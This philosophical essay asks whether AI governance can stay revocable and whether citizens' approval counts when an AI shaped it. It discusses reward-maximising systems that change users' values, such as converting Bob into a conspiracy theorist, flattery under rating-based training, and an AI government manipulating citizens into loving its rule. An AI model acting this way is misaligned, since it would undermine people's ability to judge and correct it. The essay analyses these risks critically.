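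People also need to rehearse taking over, as airline pilots practise for engine failures in simulators. A government could switch off an AI system in one district for a week each year and let officials run the services themselves. But an ordinary rehearsal after the seventh step would succeed, and might encourage everyone to take the eighth. A better rehearsal would start by sending a third of the trained staff home. If that reduced the society's ability from 30 to 20, the rehearsal would fail while a real attempt with the full staff could still succeed. The city with 20 engineers would need to rehearse with all its services at once. These exercises would be unpopular because they would make services worse for a time, and hospitals would have to use simulations instead.

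Limits set in advance would help prevent the society from gradually giving up these arrangements to save money or effort. In the example, the society could forbid any step that would take its ability below 50, and require officials to restore it by training whenever it fell below that level. The people enforcing the limit should have nothing to gain from further delegation. The *Dynamic Choice* entry describes Odysseus, who wanted to hear the Sirens and told his companions to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he struggled. A legislature can't bind itself that firmly, but it could require two votes, with an election between them, to loosen the limit, which would still let later generations change their minds.

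Competition would make these limits hard to maintain. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because firms will try harder to get round limits that sacrifice more value. A company could satisfy a rule requiring human approval by having someone click "approve" a thousand times a day. Limits would therefore work better if rival countries also adopted them, and if inspectors checked what people could do without AI rather than what they had approved.

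With such safeguards, small steps are probably the best way to approach revocable broad delegation. They can't lead to an irrevocable handover as long as people keep the steps reversible, both separately and together. If people took a step that left them unable to regain control, they would either be knowingly making the kind of big decision they had hoped to avoid by going gradually, or drifting into the handover without noticing.

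## Whether later approval counts when AI has helped to form it

Suppose a society hands its government to an AI system, and forty years later 90% of its citizens say they are glad it did. Their approval may not show that the choice was right, even though nobody knows better than they do what life under AI is like. The system has run their schools and selected their news for those forty years, and they might have approved however badly it governed.

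### When being glad is a good sign

People often decide what to do by asking whether they will be glad they did it. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) reasons this way when she stays in to work on a paper instead of seeing a film. She also imagines a drug that would warp her perceptions, so that she would make choices that seriously harmed her and be happy with them. She would be glad she had taken the drug, but that gives her no reason to take it.

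One principle that might justify such reasoning is that if you can tell you will later have a reasonable preference, and will be in at least as good a position to judge, you should have that preference now. A similar principle is plausible for beliefs. If you knew that tomorrow you would reasonably expect rain on Friday, on evidence at least as good as today's, you should expect it now. Harman rejects the principle for preferences because beliefs always aim at the truth, which stays the same, while what we can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom we love, which changes. This is why the fourteen-year-old's future love for her baby was no reason to have one at that age.

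Harman will be glad she worked on the paper because working really is the better choice, so her gladness is good evidence for that choice. She concludes that expecting to be glad is usually a reason to think a choice is right, but that other facts can defeat this reason. The gladness might be unreasonable or rest on misleading evidence. It might also come from love for a particular person, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

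Citizens under AI might approve of it because they have a false picture of how people live in countries without it. Many would also have met their partners and had their children only because of how the handover changed their lives, and people who grew up under AI might be unable to imagine themselves as voters. Love for their families and the inability to imagine another life would make their approval weaker evidence that the handover was good, even if the AI had never deceived anyone.

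### Glad either way

The same citizens might have been just as glad if their society had kept control. Harman points out that the fourteen-year-old will be glad whatever she does, because if she waits she will love the child she has later. She could therefore use the same reasoning to conclude both that she should have a baby now and that she shouldn't.

Choosing whichever option we would later be gladder about doesn't solve the problem. Harman describes a mother of four who is barely making ends meet. A fifth child would leave the whole family worse off, but once it was born she couldn't bear the thought of its not existing. She would be much gladder about her choice if she had the child than if she had prudently decided against it. Similarly, if people governed by AI loved their government and people who governed themselves merely put up with theirs, that wouldn't show that AI governed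 better.

This is a problem for a well-known standard in public policy. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein argued that a government may "nudge" people, for instance by listing the healthy dishes first on a menu, if this leaves them better off "as judged by themselves". Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, find that the standard gives no single answer for transformative choices, because people might be happy with whichever option they chose. They suggest that looking at people's welfare may settle some of these cases, despite serious doubts about whether we can compare such different goods. For a handover to AI, this would mean asking whether people then lived longer, suffered less and had closer friendships, as well as whether they approved. These measures would be most useful if the AI had no part in choosing them.

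Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, considers one person deciding for another, which is closer to a government deciding for its citizens. An old French circus clown once said on television that his father, "bless him", had broken his legs when the clown was a child so that he would walk comically. The clown was apparently sincere, but few of us would conclude that his father did the right thing.

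Howard thinks the father's mistake was to consider only how his son would feel with broken legs. The son would also have been glad with sound legs, and his father would have had better reason to trust that gladness. A boy with broken legs has few careers open to him besides clowning, and may come to love it because it is what he has left. The philosopher Jon Elster called such attitudes adaptive preferences, which people unconsciously adjust to fit a reduced set of options. Howard thinks predicted approval justifies a decision if the person would reasonably be glad of it and would reasonably have regretted the alternative.

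An irrevocable handover deliberately and permanently removes the option of self-government. Citizens would then have a strong motive to stop wanting it, and it would be hard to tell their contentment from resignation. Howard's comparison is a useful check on this, but it often doesn't settle the question. If people would reasonably be glad either way, as Howard thinks a deaf child would be with or without a cochlear implant, we have to decide on other grounds.

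### Combining the values before and after

Requiring people's approval both before and after a change is not enough, as Pettigrew (2022) shows in *Nudging for changing selves*. Suppose someone values becoming a parent at 128 and staying childless at 120. If they adopt a child, these values will drop to 12 and 8. They prefer parenthood both before and after adopting, but they would give up a life they value at 120 for one they would value at only 12.

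Pettigrew would instead apply his weighted average of present and future selves, and allow a nudge only if the average favours it both before and after the choice. If the present self has three-quarters of the weight, adopting scores 0.75 × 128 + 0.25 × 12 = 99 before the choice. Staying childless scores 120, so a government shouldn't nudge this person to adopt. In another case, someone values childlessness at 12 and parenthood at 8, but would value parenthood at 128 after adopting. Adopting then scores 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 128 = 38, and the nudge is legitimate even though the person doesn't now want a child.

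That result may be acceptable for parenthood, but it is worrying for AI. The citizen discussed earlier now rates self-government at 8 and a handover at 3, and her rating of self-government would fade to 6 if her country kept it. With the same weights, self-government scores 7.5. If she would come to rate the handover at 10, the handover scores 4.75 and fails the test. But if the AI could get her to rate it above 21, it would pass. The more thoroughly an AI changed people's values, the more easily a handover could pass the test, unless people gave less weight to selves they no longer recognized.

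Many people have never decided how much weight to give their later selves. Pettigrew thinks a government may nudge them only if it has strong evidence that they would set the weights to favour the nudge. Otherwise it would be shaping its citizens' aims, which he compares to party propaganda in schools. He objects to letting an actor with so much power over people's lives decide what they want. He doesn't object to outside influence as such, since nobody forms their aims alone. The same objection applies to an AI government, however high its citizens' later ratings, and it seems to protect them better than the arithmetic does.

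### Giving every set of values a veto

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) start from how engineers train AI. In the usual mathematical model, a system takes a series of actions and receives a reward for each. The reward represents what a person wants, and the rule for calculating it never changes. In Carroll and colleagues' model, the rule can change, because a person can be in different states of mind, each with its own way of scoring the system's actions. Some of those actions move the person from one state to another.

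Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first Bob scores being shown one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further one at +100. If the system adds up the scores Bob gives at each step, the total is −100 after the first step, zero after the second and positive from the third on, so the most rewarding policy is to convert him.

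Judging by Bob's final state of mind gives the system even more freedom, because his original objection no longer counts. Carroll and colleagues think something similar happens when language models are trained on people's ratings of finished answers, and that this may help explain why models flatter their users. If developers trained an AI government to maximize its approval rating, it would have a similar incentive. Using only Bob's initial values avoids the conversion, but if he had started as a conspiracy theorist, the system would have worked to keep him one.

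Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each either risks rewarding unwanted influence or is too cautious. Their most protective proposal is that a system's behaviour should be "unambiguously desirable", meaning at least as good as doing nothing by every set of values the person might come to have. The invented scores below illustrate this with two sets of values. A score of 0 means no better or worse than doing nothing.

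| What AI does | By the values people have before | By the values they have after | Does it pass? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Helps doctors find tumours | +4 | +5 | Yes |
| Teaches a reluctant child to read | −2 | +9 | No |
| Takes over the government | −5 | +7 | No |

Under this rule, an AI government could not justify itself by changing its citizens until they liked it. But the rule also forbids teaching the child, who hates the lessons now and will be grateful for the rest of their life. In Bob's case, it permits only doing nothing. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that the rule would probably often recommend inaction in real situations too. It counts every set of values that a person could come to have, so it might forbid a programme that made people less cruel, because some of them could have learned to enjoy cruelty.

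The rule also favours whatever we count as doing nothing. Before a handover, that means leaving people in charge. Forty years later, someone might apply the rule to a proposal to restore elections and count leaving the AI in charge as doing nothing. The contented citizens' values would then be enough to block the proposal.

Carroll and colleagues accept that we can't tell from the scores alone which influence is legitimate. If Bob's system had offered him piano lessons that he dreaded and then came to love, the scores could have been the same, and most of us would be pleased for him. The difference must lie partly in something the scores don't measure, such as how his preferences changed.

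### Asking how the preference arose

John Rawls imagined a psychiatrist who considers giving a patient a treatment, such as shock therapy, that will make her abandon one of her philosophical beliefs and later endorse the treatment. Rawls thought her later endorsement would do nothing to justify the treatment. Howard explains the worry as a kind of circle, in which the psychiatrist justifies the treatment by saying the patient will be glad of it, but his only explanation for why she will be glad is that he will have treated her.

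Howard thinks Rawls dismisses the patient's endorsement too quickly. She may have developed new values over the years and be able to defend them without mentioning the treatment. All values have causes, and parents influence their children's values all the time without asking. So it seems better to ask whether the person knew about the influence, could have resisted it, and can now give their own reasons.

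Knowing about an influence can weaken it. In an experiment described in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), people discussed one of 60 British policy questions with a chatbot designed to persuade them. Some first saw a card that disclosed this aim and quoted the chatbot's instructions word for word. The card reduced persuasion on every question by an estimated 2 points or more, while a simple label had only a small effect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a little instruction about AI can also protect people. We have good reason to discount a preference that someone would not have formed had they known what was influencing them.

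If we trusted only preferences that people formed knowingly and could have resisted, we would have to discount nearly everyone's. Children can't resist their upbringing, and people raised in democracies mostly learned to approve of democracy before they could question it. We could instead ask whether adults endorse their values once they understand where those values came from. Pettigrew points out that this requirement is weak, because someone nudged into parenthood may fully endorse both their new aims and how they acquired them. An AI-run school could likewise teach its pupils to be proud of their schooling.

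Parts of Kanwal and Tran's own proposal have a similar weakness. They want AI's influence to keep a person's immediate wants, longer-term goals and deeper values in reasonable harmony, and to lead to results that the person ultimately endorses. A population that had grown entirely content under AI could satisfy both conditions. Protection against this would have to come from their other requirements, including that AI not manipulate people and that changes in people's values be well grounded in knowledge.

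The next table compares the three approaches. Its second case is Omar, who wanted to become someone who defers to whoever judges best.

| Case | Weighted average | Veto for every set of values | How the preference arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reluctant child learns to read | Accept, if the later benefit is large enough | Reject | Reject, if the child could not refuse |
| Omar, fully informed, lets AI teach him to defer | Accept | Reject | Accept |
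| AI secretly makes citizens love its rule | Accept, if they love it enough | Reject | Reject |

None of these approaches gives a plausible answer in all three cases. The veto rules out Omar's choice because he still likes making his own decisions, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot directly represent his wish to change. Asking how a preference arose works well for Omar and the deceived citizens, but badly for the child.

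For children, it may help to ask what an influence leaves them able to do. A child who learns to read can later read books that criticize the school and may decide that it was wrong about almost everything, whereas a child who learns only to trust the AI has no comparable way to discover a mistake. By this test, good education is acceptable and indoctrination is not, though there is no sharp line between them and people would disagree about many real curricula.

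### How far AI can move opinion

All this matters more because AI can influence what people think. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. The debaters moved people's ratings 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

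Across the first two experiments, 48% of people who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% for the various groups of human persuaders. AI also influenced what people did. In the last experiment, it was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

The advantage seems to come from the amount of information AI can supply. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to a debater's message length and writing speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Learning a lot of relevant facts is often a good reason to change one's mind, so a large effect doesn't by itself mean that AI manipulated anyone. We would also need to know whether the information was true and what the AI left out.

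We can learn little from these experiments about lasting changes in values. Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions immediately after conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. Someone who learns that a tax would raise less money than they thought may change their mind about the tax without changing their values. Participants could also hear other views afterwards from friends, newspapers and rival chatbots, whereas an AI government might influence its citizens for decades and control most of what they read.

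The studies also tested adults, while an AI government would probably influence children most. Kanwal and Tran cite the political scientist Ronald Inglehart's argument that people's core values depend on the conditions they grew up in, and that a society's values change as new generations replace older ones. If that is right, an AI government could transform a society's values without persuading any adults. But short experiments on policy opinions don't show that AI could do this, and it would be a mistake to dismiss all later approval by assuming that it could.

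### Approval that would be evidence

Approval is evidence of good government to the extent that people would be less likely to approve of a bad one. Suppose we think an AI government is equally likely to be good or bad, and then learn that 90% of its citizens approve of it. The table shows how much this should change our estimate, using invented probabilities.

| Who shapes opinion | Chance of such approval if the government is good | Chance if it is bad | Chance that it is good, given the approval |
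|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mostly the AI | 0.95 | 0.90 | 51% |
| Mostly people independent of it | 0.95 | 0.10 | 90% |

In the first row, we learn almost nothing from the survey, because the AI would probably have won the same approval even if it had governed badly. We would learn more if the citizens did not approve despite its influence, because the chance that the government was good would then fall from 50% to 33%. Complaints from people whom AI has taught to be content therefore deserve particular attention.

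Researchers could learn more from people's approval by comparing it with the attitudes of people who had chosen differently. Suppose 85% of people in an AI-governed region are glad of the arrangement, and 85% in a similar self-governing region are glad they kept control. Paul and Sunstein describe this pattern, which favours neither arrangement. If only 35% of the self-governing people were glad and many of the rest wanted to join the other region, Howard's comparison would favour AI governance. Both groups would need accurate information about each other from sources that the AI didn't control.

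Researchers could also test whether approval survives when the AI's influence stops. Kanwal and Tran describe an experiment before the 2018 American elections in which people who lost access to Facebook became less politically polarized and reported greater well-being. Some of their earlier attitudes had apparently depended on continuing to use it. Researchers could similarly ask randomly chosen citizens to spend a year with news, teachers and advisers independent of the AI. These citizens should keep the AI's medical care and other services, since they might otherwise mistake missing those services for approving of its rule. If support fell from 90% to 50%, much of it had depended on the AI's continuing influence. If it stayed near 90%, that would be encouraging, though a year might not undo the effects of a whole childhood.

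The reasons people gave for their approval would matter too. "The courts no longer treat the poor worse than the rich" is better evidence than "I can't imagine living any other way", because outsiders can check the claim and many opponents of a handover also care about fair courts. We shouldn't insist on reasons that everyone today would accept, since people's values sometimes improve. But citizens who have seen something we missed should be able to explain it.

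Approval of AI government would be most convincing from someone who had dreaded it, lived under it for years knowing how it tried to influence her, spent time away from it and then chose to return. Her approval would count for more if AI had also left her better able to criticize it. After an irrevocable handover, people who sincerely approved could meet some of these conditions, but they could not show their approval by keeping an arrangement they were free to end.
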